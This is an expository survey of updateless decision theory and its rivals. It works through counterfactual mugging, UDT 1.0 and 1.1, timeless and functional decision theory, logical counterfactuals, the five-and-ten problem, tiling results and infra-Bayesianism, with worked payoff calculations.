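Dai illustrates this with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. The agent states the probability that each ball will be red as it comes out, and earns a logarithmic score for accuracy. Suppose that the first ball is red. The agent's next prediction, r, matters only in the half of all possible draws that begin with red, so its contribution to the expected score is

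½ · [4/9 · log₂ r + 5/9 · log₂(1 − r)]

This is highest when r is 4/9, which is also the answer from ordinary updating. An updating agent would first rescale to remove the factor ½, but that doesn't change which r is best.

The two methods can disagree when the agent's output for X affects what happens in a world where the agent never receives X.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes such a case. Omega, an honest and very reliable predictor, tells an agent that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks for $100. Had it landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 after tails. The agent learns all this only after the toss and will never meet Omega again.

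Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly every branch of the universe. The agent therefore can't console itself with the thought that its counterparts elsewhere are collecting the money. (A reader pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had written in 2007 about work by Korff that contained the same puzzle.)

By the prior, a policy of paying is worth

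½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = 4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. The UDT agent pays, because its answer to the request determines both what it does after tails and what Omega predicts after heads. Omega need not be perfect. Paying loses $100 in one case and may gain $10,000 in an equally likely one, so the agent pays whenever doing so raises the probability of a favourable prediction by more than 1 percentage point.

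AIXI refuses to pay because it has already seen the coin land tails, which removes every program that generated heads from its sum. If AIXI believes Omega's description, nearly all the remaining weight is on programs in which paying costs $100 and brings nothing in return.

Removing the update from AIXI's formula would not be enough to make it pay, because its calculation would still show no advantage in planning to pay. AIXI's environments respond only to actions in the history that actually occurs, and after heads AIXI never receives the request. No program in its prior can therefore make the $10,000 depend on how AIXI would have answered. Such a dependence would require one of the extended environments of Alexander and colleagues, which can run an agent on a history that never happened.

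A contract is different, because signing it is an action that AIXI takes. Suppose that someone offers the agent a free and binding agreement to pay after tails. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* works out what causal and evidential agents would do at different times, on the assumption that Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and running a simulation:

| Agent | Before the scan | After the scan, before seeing the coin | After seeing tails |
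|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Signs | Refuses | Refuses |
| Evidential | Signs | Signs | Refuses |
| UDT | Signs | Signs | Signs |
| AIXI | Signs | Depends on its prior | Refuses |

The last row assumes that AIXI has learned that Omega's scans detect contracts. For the middle column, let p be the weight that AIXI gives to programs in which signing after the scan still brings the payment after heads. Signing brings in an expected 5,000p dollars and costs 50 dollars, so AIXI signs if p is above 0.01. These programs are false hypotheses, and similar ones could make AIXI take one box in Newcomb's problem.

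Causal and evidential agents want to commit in advance to actions they will later refuse to take. LessWrong treats this inconsistency as the main problem UDT solves. It also treats it as a practical problem for AI, because an agent that foresaw the inconsistency would have a reason to rewrite its own code. A UDT agent behaves as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make.

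The table also assumes that the agent is sure it is not the simulation. Suppose instead that Omega runs the simulation only after heads, and asks the simulated agent for $100 too. Real and simulated requests are then equally likely. A causal agent that gives even odds to being in the simulation, and cares only about the real agent's money, expects to gain $5,000 and lose $50 by paying, so it pays without any updateless reasoning.

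### Is paying a way of winning?

Nesov left this as a question. An agent that refuses can say that the coin has already landed and that nothing it does now will bring in $10,000. One commenter on Nesov's post answered by reversing the story. Suppose the coin lands heads, and Omega says it would have paid $10,000, but its simulation of the agent refused to hand over $100. The agent would then wish it were the kind that pays. The commenter argued that since the two cases were equally likely, the agent should be that kind, which means paying when asked.

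A symmetrical variant removes luck. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the other result. An agent that would pay after either result is certain to gain $9,900, while one that would refuse after either gets nothing. This is good evidence that an agent benefits from caring about how it would have acted after the other result, but it doesn't settle Nesov's case, where the agent that pays after tails is $100 poorer.

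A UDT agent pays Omega only if its prior makes paying the better policy, so it doesn't hand over money to everyone who tells the right story. Another reader invented No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000p, so the agent should pay only if p is below about 0.33. A UDT agent still uses the p in its prior after Omega has appeared. If that prior gave them even odds, the agent would refuse Omega, because refusing would be worth $5,000 and paying only $2,475.

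### Two copies that have to differ

In 2010 Dai found a flaw in his algorithm. Suppose Omega copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently, and nothing otherwise.

The original algorithm, now called UDT 1.0, considers only what to return for the input it has received. Copy 1 therefore has to estimate what its choice implies about copy 2:

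1. If choosing A implies that the other copy also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the other chooses B. Both options are worth nothing.
2. If choosing A implies that the other chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the other chooses A. Both options are worth $10, so copy 1 may as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, and both get nothing.

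The formula does not make this failure inevitable. Copy 1 would choose A if its mathematical intuition treated copy 2's choice of B as fixed, and copy 2 would choose B if its own treated copy 1's choice of A as fixed. But UDT 1.0 has no rule that would produce this pair of beliefs, and a designer who built them in would be doing the coordinating for the agent.

Dai's remedy was to have the agent choose the whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once. Of the four possible mappings in this case, two give the same output for both numbers and earn nothing, while "A for 1, B for 2" and "B for 1, A for 2" earn $10 for each copy. The agent needs a fixed rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first of the best mappings in alphabetical order. Both copies then select "A for 1, B for 2", and each gives the output listed for its own number.

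McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), states both versions formally. Let M be the mathematical intuition, and let f be a mapping from inputs to outputs:

UDT 1.0: on input X, return the Y that maximises Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

UDT 1.1: find the f that maximises Σ M(f, E) · U(E), then return f(X)

Both sums are over every list E of execution histories. In the first line, M(X, Y, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm returns Y on input X. In the second, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm follows f for all inputs. McAllister notes that the search for f does not depend on any input, so the agent can search once, remember the result and never calculate an expected utility again.

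That single search can be enormous. An agent with two possible outputs and ten possible inputs has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 mappings to compare. If its input is instead a string of 20 bits, it has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and so 2 to the power of 1,048,576 mappings. Dai described his algorithms as brute-force searches only for simplicity, and any real agent would need a shortcut.

UDT 1.0 can also get less than it could when the copies need to agree. In an example from LessWrong, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and asks for either $10 or $20. It gets nothing unless a simulation of it, shown the other side of the coin, asks for the same amount. Suppose the agent believes with probability c that the simulation will ask for $10, regardless of its own choice. Asking for $10 is then worth 10c and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − c), so UDT 1.0 asks for $10 whenever c is above 2/3. If it has the same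 belief whichever side it sees, it gets $10 every time and has no reason to change. UDT 1.1 directly compares mappings from observations to actions, so it always asks for $20.

### Threats as policies

An agent that chooses policies may also carry out threats even when doing so leaves it worse off. In LessWrong's example, Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down if he steals from her, and he steals something small anyway. Under standard game theory, Alice should now let the matter go because pursuing Bob would only add to her losses, so her threat was irrational from the start.

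Suppose that the theft costs Alice 3 and the pursuit another 10. Bob can tell what kind of person she is, and he steals with probability 0.9 if she would let it go but only 0.05 if she would not:

pursue: 0.05 × (3 + 10) = 0.65

let it go: 0.9 × 3 = 2.7

The policy of pursuing thieves has the smaller expected loss, so a UDT agent would follow it even after the theft. It would stop being better if Bob stole from pursuers more than about 21 per cent of the time. As in counterfactual mugging, the agent accepts a loss in its current situation because the same policy gains more in others.

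### Timeless and functional decision theory

Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list in 2003 that AIXI is vulnerable in problems like the prisoner's dilemma because it cannot reflect on itself. His timeless decision theory (TDT), which was unpublished when it prompted Dai's article, treats a choice as the result of an abstract computation that may run in several places. The agent draws a causal diagram that includes this computation and works out what would follow if its result were different. In Newcomb's problem, both the forecast and the act depend on the computation, so a TDT agent takes one box. TDT keeps the method of causal decision theory but applies the intervention to the computation behind the act instead of to the act itself.

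A TDT agent still updates on what it has seen, so when the coin lands tails in counterfactual mugging, it rules out the world in which Omega pays. Many readers therefore expect it to refuse Omega's request. LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging* says that TDT's answer seems undefined, and reports Yudkowsky's argument that an agent should pay if the problem keeps recurring, because paying makes it more likely to receive $10,000 in the next round. A causal agent could also accept this reason for paying.

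An agent using functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares introduced in 2017, also imagines a different output for its decision function wherever that function is computed. Unlike a TDT agent, it evaluates the output using its prior, so it pays Omega. FDT differs from UDT mainly in how the agent works out what else would change if the output did. According to Soares, quoted on LessWrong, Dai does not endorse FDT's reliance on diagrams like those causal theorists use. Dai would rather treat the agent's output as an unknown mathematical fact and ask what else is probable given that fact, much as an evidential agent conditions on its act.

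The difference matters when a predictor uses a program that looks nothing like the agent's but is equivalent to it. Whoever draws the diagram has to know that both programs depend on the same function. In Dai's approach, the agent has to discover the connection using its mathematical intuition. Neither approach includes a complete method for finding such connections.

| Theory | What changes with the choice | What the agent takes as given | Reply to Omega after tails |
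|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | The effects of the act | Its observations and the forecast | Refuses |
| EDT | Whatever the act is evidence about | Its observations | Refuses |
| TDT | Whatever depends on its computation | Its observations | Disputed |
| FDT | Whatever depends on its decision function | Its prior | Pays |
| UDT 1.0 | Whatever depends on its output for one input | Its prior | Pays |
| UDT 1.1 | Whatever depends on its whole mapping | Its prior | Pays |

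### Cooperating with agents out of reach

Of these theories, only CDT requires a causal connection between the agent and whatever depends on its choice. Under the others, an agent might therefore have reason to cooperate with agents it can never contact. This is called acausal cooperation, and it extends Hofstadter's superrationality to agents that have different goals but decide in similar ways.

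Suppose two civilisations are too far apart ever to exchange a signal. Each can use its resources for its own aims, which produces 4 units of value by its own standards, or for the other's aims, which produces 7 units by the other's standards, because each lives where the other's favourite projects take fewer resources. Each gets 7 if both help but only 4 if both serve themselves. Let d be the amount by which one civilisation's decision to help raises the probability that the other helps. Helping means giving up 4 units for an expected gain of 7d, so it is worthwhile when d is above 4/7, or about 0.57. For a causal agent d is zero, so it never helps.

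AIXI would not help either, whatever it believed about the other civilisation's reasoning, because its utility is the sum of the rewards it receives, and nothing in the distant region can affect those rewards. Acausal cooperation makes sense only for agents that care about things they will never observe. Dai found in the 2002 reply that Hutter's model lacked this kind of goal.

In practice, an agent would have to estimate what distant civilisations value and how closely their reasoning resembles its own, and it could never check whether they had kept their side of the bargain. UDT 1.1 does not supply these estimates. Its method of coordination works when the agents have the same code and preferences, because they then search the same list of mappings and break ties the same way.

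A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes two people who each design an AI to play a single prisoner's dilemma. The AIs can't see each other's source code, and each designer receives their own AI's total score. The commenter thinks it rational for the designers themselves to defect in such a game, so they should apparently build AIs that defect, even if this means adding an exception to an updateless algorithm. To avoid exceptions, the commenter suggests building an AI that responds to each input with the answer its creator, given unlimited time, would have written for it in a giant table. Such an AI would pay Omega. Whether it cooperated with the other AI would depend on what its creator thought about the other designer.

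Agents that reason identically may still fail to coordinate if their preferences differ. Dai posed a game for two agents that are alike except in their preferences. If both choose C or both choose D, neither gets anything. If the first chooses C and the second D, the first gets 4 and the second gets 5. If the first chooses D and the second C, the first gets 5 and the second gets 4. Both agents want to avoid making the same choice, but they prefer different outcomes, and Dai could find no principled way for them to pick one.

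## Do updateless procedures handle the problems better?

Updateless procedures do better than causal and evidential ones on most of the problems described so far, provided the agent can tell what would follow from each of its possible outputs. Nobody has found a general method for working this out, and an agent can make serious mistakes when it tries, even if every step of its reasoning is valid.

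### If the agent knows what follows from each output

Suppose that the mathematical intuition is perfect and so is the predictor. UDT then gets these results:

| Problem | UDT's output | UDT's payoff | Causal agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Transparent boxes | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | 3 | 1 |
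| Absent-minded driver | Continue with probability 2/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts the million in the second box only if it forecasts that the agent will take just that box on seeing it full. A causal agent would take both, so it finds the box empty. When UDT receives the input "full", it compares what the whole world program would produce for each possible output. The predictor fills the box if the output is "one box" and leaves it empty if the output is "both boxes", so UDT takes the million and leaves the visible $1,000.

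The driver receives the same input at both junctions, so UDT follows the best plan made in advance. A driver who uses causal decision theory can do equally well, but only if he has the right beliefs about which junction he is at, and UDT doesn't need those beliefs.

UDT also resists blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who can release a computer virus that will cost an AI agent $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The virus would cost the researcher just as much, so the researcher releases it only if quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying saves a causal agent $50 million, so it pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. A UDT agent would refuse to pay, so the researcher doesn't release it.

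### Outputs that the agent will not give

A deterministic program returns only one output for a given input. If UDT returns "one box", then "UDT returns both boxes" is a false mathematical statement, like "7 + 5 = 13". To compare the two outputs, the agent has to work out what would happen if that statement were true, which is known as the problem of logical counterfactuals.

Classical logic and probability theory don't help an agent reason about an output it is certain it won't produce. In classical logic, a false statement implies everything. In probability theory, the agent would have to condition on an event of probability zero, which means dividing by zero. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) adds that most philosophical accounts of counterfactuals concern things that could have happened, whereas this agent must reason about something logically impossible.

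### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent knows its own source code and spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the $5 leads to x dollars and taking the $10 leads to y dollars, where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10.

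The search may succeed, though one would expect it to fail. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. P is then true. The agent does get $5, and the second half holds because the agent does not take the $10, and a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true.
3. The agent's formal system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves P.
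4. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that the $10 is worthless, and the proof is correct only because the agent takes the $5. Löb's theorem makes this kind of self-fulfilling proof possible. It harms the agent here, but it also lets two FairBots cooperate.

Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs for the five-and-ten problem. An agent could look for short proofs first and take whichever bill it proves to be better. This works in the simple case, where a short proof shows that taking the $10 yields $10. When the universe's behaviour is harder to calculate, this proof gets longer but the spurious one hardly does, so the agent may find the spurious one first. Adding uncertainty often fails too. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the same mistake when reasoning about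 that case.

Another fix is to make the agent try every action now and then. If similar choices keep coming up, it will learn that the $10 bill is worth $10. But in Newcomb's problem such trials can mislead the agent, as they did Bell and colleagues' learners, which could settle only on taking both boxes.

Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the question. Their agents choose among competing hypotheses that act like expert advisers, and the theory defines only the reward an agent actually obtains, not the reward it would have obtained from another option. They prove that such agents learn to take one box when Newcomb's problem is repeated. They also remark that, as far as they know, decision theorists have never formally explained how to assign the conditional probabilities that Newcomb-like problems require.

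### Counterfactuals or conditional probabilities?

Meulemans and colleagues object that functional decision theory relies on interventions that nobody has yet defined mathematically. They prefer to condition on the agent's action.

*Logical counterfactuals are brittle use conditionals* argues that interventions would work poorly even if someone defined them. Real agents can only approximate UDT, and two agents will do so differently, so they run different programs. If one intervenes on its own program's output, the other's output stays the same. Both therefore defect in a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 and 0 otherwise), as causal agents do.

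The agent might hope that the other happens to run exactly the same program. Let c be the probability of this, and let y be the probability that a different program would cooperate. Cooperating is then better only if

2c > (1 − c)(1 + y)

so c must be above 1/3 even if different programs never cooperate. There are so many ways to approximate a theory that c will usually be tiny. An agent that conditions on its output needs only a strong enough correlation between the two moves.

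One reader replied that a node for "the decision function" in a causal diagram is a practical modelling device, so an agent may treat two similar programs as one node. That would restore cooperation, but it still requires a standard for how similar the programs must be. Conditioning also has a weakness when an agent is almost certain of its output, as in Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic-ray example.

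### When more computing power makes an agent poorer

In a variant of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", the agent has far more computing power than the predictor and can simulate it. The predictor has the agent's source code but too little computing power to run it, so it reasons about the code in general terms.

Suppose the agent first runs the predictor to work out the forecast. The forecast is then a known fact, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the forecast is. The predictor cannot follow the agent's whole calculation, but it can predict that an agent that calculates the forecast first will take both boxes. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A slower agent that cannot run the predictor might treat the forecast as depending on its own output, take one box and get $1,000,000.

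UDT avoids updating on its observations, but a strong mathematical intuition still updates on the results of its own calculations. The obvious remedy is "logical updatelessness", in which the agent chooses how to respond to a calculation's result from the standpoint it had before calculating. Without it, the agent may want to restrict its own later choices. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that has not yet worked out a certain value but knows how it will choose once it has. The agent might want to commit to the other choice now, and so would prefer a different decision theory. The post compares this to poker, where players accept some losses to behave the same way whether or not they hold a secret.

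It is unclear how far back the agent should go. An agent can have a sensible prior over coin tosses before it sees any coins, but it has hardly any sensible opinions about mathematics before it has done any calculation. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) discusses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that improves as it runs. Its early beliefs can be almost anything, so the commitments an agent would have made based on them are nearly arbitrary.

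### Paying for gains that will not come

Many philosophers reject UDT, even when it is assumed to have perfect mathematical intuition, because its agents pay for benefits they know they will never receive. In counterfactual mugging, the agent hands over $100 after seeing that it has lost the coin toss.

In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill gave a harsher example. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will kill the agent, while the right box is empty and costs $100. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because it predicted that the agent would take the right box. Functional decision theory tells the agent to take the left box, even though the agent can see the bomb.

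The usual reply is to evaluate the policy as a whole. An agent that goes left whatever it sees will almost never find a bomb. If it values its life at L dollars, always going left costs L × 10⁻²⁴ dollars on average, while always going right costs almost exactly $100, so going left is better unless L is above 10²⁶. MacAskill asks about the one case in a trillion trillion where this policy turns out badly.

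Both calculations are correct, and the disagreement is over whether to judge the act or the policy. Weatherson argued that evidentialists cannot coherently appeal to winning, because they choose acts based on their current situation. An updateless agent has a better case for appealing to winning, since it chooses by the same prior average that is used to measure the winnings. Someone who has just seen the bomb may still reasonably ask why that average should matter now.

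Neal, who thinks that CDT gives the right answer in all these cases, starts from the smoking lesion and changes it in steps until it becomes Newcomb's problem. In the first version, the lesion affects only the desire to smoke, and nearly everyone agrees that the agent should smoke. In the second, the lesion affects which decision rule people use. Functional decision theory appears to recommend smoking here too, so its defenders have to say at which step the right answer changes. They can point to the step where something examines the agent's decision function and acts on the result, which a lesion never does.

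### Would an updateless agent want to change itself?

A common argument for UDT is that causal and evidential agents would want to rewrite their own code, while a UDT agent would not. Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance, and that an agent's properties "tile" if its earlier versions trust its later ones. The earlier agent may also be a human and the later one an AI system, or the reverse.

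They knew of no published proof that UDT tiles, and they supply some proofs that they describe as sketches. The first concerns UDT 1.1 and assumes that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another in which it only pretends to and then behaves as the rewritten agent would. The two policies produce the same outward behaviour, so in a fair world they are equally good, and the agent never has a reason to prefer rewriting itself.

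Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because UDT 1.1 settles everything in one calculation and never has to trust a later decision. UDT 1.0 does have to trust its later decisions, because it decides separately for each input. Their main theorem shows that, under several assumptions, UDT 1.0 will not strictly prefer any modification that changes its response to a single input. For example, the agent must know that it will follow UDT 1.0 later, though it need not know what it will choose, and its separate choices must not need coordinating.

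The most demanding assumption is that the agent values a future best choice at least as highly as if it already knew what that choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it. An agent with limited computing power would rarely meet this condition. Demski and colleagues do not yet have a theorem for agents that are uncertain about mathematics.

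### Updating first

One argument for building an updateless agent is that a good agent would rewrite itself to stop updating anyway. In *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (2025), Wyeth answers that an agent that rewrote itself would become updateless only about future decisions and would keep what it already knew. An agent that is updateless from the start instead honours every bargain it would have made under its initial prior, including bargains with worlds its designers already know are not their own.

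Suppose that the prior gives a weight of 0.01 to worlds like ours and 0.99 to others, where predictors reward agents that would pay in ours. If paying costs 10 units here and gains 1 unit there, the policy is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89

so a UDT agent pays, and no amount of evidence about where it is will stop it. Wyeth calls this a tax and regards it as a failure of alignment, because the agent's designers care only about the world they live in. He would let agents update at least until they know as much as their designers, perhaps without the ability to rewrite their own code until then. People who want to adopt UDT themselves should start from their current beliefs. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* makes the general point that a demand for complete consistency over time can conflict with learning.

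The agent's tax depends on what the predictors look at. In an example from Demski and colleagues, Omega asks the agent for $10 if a coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100 if it would have handed over the $10 after heads. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent first watches some practice tosses. Let h be the probability of heads that the agent infers from them.

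If Omega considers only what the agent would do after those same practice tosses, paying is worth 100(1 − h) − 10h. The UDT agent therefore pays only if h is below 10/11, just as if it had updated on the practice tosses. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses that the agent might have seen, paying after any particular set contributes

50 − 10h

multiplied by the probability of that set. This is always positive, so the agent pays even if it is nearly certain of heads. UDT thus ignores evidence only where something in another possible world responds to what the agent does in this one. Wyeth's objection keeps its force if the prior contains many worlds of that kind.

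### Dai's reassessment

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai wrote that he was unsure whether UDT was even on the right track. It had at first looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once, but he now listed the problems it had raised, most of which he considered wide open.

Several problems with updateless decision theory (UDT) concern the agent's values and knowledge. UDT assumes that an agent doesn't favour itself over its copies, but people apparently do. It turns disputes about anthropic probability into differences of preference, without explaining where those preferences come from. It also assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which humans can't.

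Others concern game theory. Two agents may each gain by committing themselves before working out what the other will do, so each has a reason to think less and commit sooner. In another of Dai's puzzles, two UDT agents and one CDT agent meet in random pairs to play a single prisoner's dilemma, and nobody knows who is who. With the usual payoffs, a UDT agent has an even chance of meeting the other UDT agent:

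cooperate: ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5

defect: ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1

The UDT agents therefore cooperate, and the CDT agent gets 5 whenever it plays. The CDT agent has no reason to become more like the UDT agents, which weakens the argument that other agents would convert to UDT. One reader saw nothing special in this, since a player always benefits from being mistaken for someone whose choices match the other player's. In another reply, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy argued that work on a theory called infra-Bayesianism had vindicated the intuition behind UDT, but none of its formal versions.

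### Infra-Bayesianism

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything that could happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is, roughly, a set of probability distributions. It can describe one feature of the world and leave the rest open, so the agent can use a true hypothesis without completely modeling a world that contains the agent itself. The agent picks the policy with the best worst case across the distributions in the set.

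For Newcomb's problem, the set contains one environment for each possible forecast. If the agent's choice contradicts the forecast, the history ends and counts as infinitely good. The worst case therefore never includes a wrong forecast:

one box: the worse of 1,000,000 (forecast right) and ∞ (forecast wrong) = 1,000,000

both boxes: the worse of ∞ (forecast wrong) and 1,000 (forecast right) = 1,000

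The agent takes one box. AIXI's prior also contains programs that stop when the agent contradicts a forecast, but AIXI counts the missing reward as zero.

The update rule keeps the value of possibilities that observation has ruled out. In counterfactual mugging, the environment where the forecast is "pays" carries over ½ × $10,000 = $5,000 from heads, and the one where it is "refuses" carries over nothing. After tails, paying is worth $5,000 − $50 = $4,950 in the worst case and refusing is worth 0, so the agent pays. *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* notes that the method matches EDT in Newcomb's problem but not in counterfactual mugging.

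*Belief functions and decision theory* proves that, on a single problem whose environment depends on the agent's policy, infra-Bayesianism picks the same policy as UDT. The post calls this "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes the agent already has the right hypothesis. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* therefore studies repeated problems, in which the agent has to learn. It proves that the agent's results approach the best possible if the problem is "pseudocausal". This condition fails if an agent could follow a bad policy without ever reaching a situation where the best policy would act differently.

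| Problem | Does the learning agent find the best policy? |
|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Yes, it takes one box |
| Blackmail over a hidden scandal or infestation | Yes, it refuses to pay |
| Counterfactual mugging | Yes, it pays |
| Transparent boxes, empty only if the agent would take both on seeing that | Yes |
| Transparent boxes, full only if the agent would take one on seeing that, perfect predictor | Not necessarily |
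| The same, if the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake | Yes, after enough rounds |
| Absent-minded driver | Not covered, since the agent must remember its history |

If the predictor is perfect and fills the box only for one-boxers, an agent that would take both boxes never sees a full one. An agent that would take one box when it sees a full one can't refute the forecast "takes both", because the box is empty under that forecast. The worst case is $1,000 for both agents, so the better policy scores no higher under the theory. If the predictor fills the box by mistake 1 per cent of the time, an agent that then takes one box contradicts the forecast. The chance that the false forecast survives 500 rounds is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent.

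Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes". The table supports a slightly weaker claim. The version for agents that can be copied gives definite answers to anthropic problems, but Kosoy calls its behaviour bizarre. One could accept this behaviour by holding that, among several copies of a person, only the best-off matter, but Kosoy dislikes that view. In Dai's three-player puzzle, Kosoy expects identical infra-Bayesian agents to cooperate, while agents with different priors might all defect. Dai was not persuaded, and thought it would be unsatisfactory for the choice of prior to be arbitrary.

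Planning for the worst can also give worse results when most worlds are safe, as Aryal and colleagues found in 2026. Their agents chose repeatedly between two options, and in "risky" worlds the option that gave rewards more often could also bring a loss of 1,000. In tests where 99 per cent of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that expected only 1 per cent to be risky had a catastrophe rate of 65 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with an accurate prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median loss relative to the best policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior.

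Learning with sets of distributions can also take too much computation. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give an efficient algorithm for a case where rewards are linear and each hypothesis places linear constraints on average outcomes. Over T rounds, its total shortfall from the best guaranteed reward grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. They also prove that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard. In their model, the possible outcomes depend on the option the learner takes and not on its policy, so the algorithm does not yet cover a predictor that reads the agent's code.
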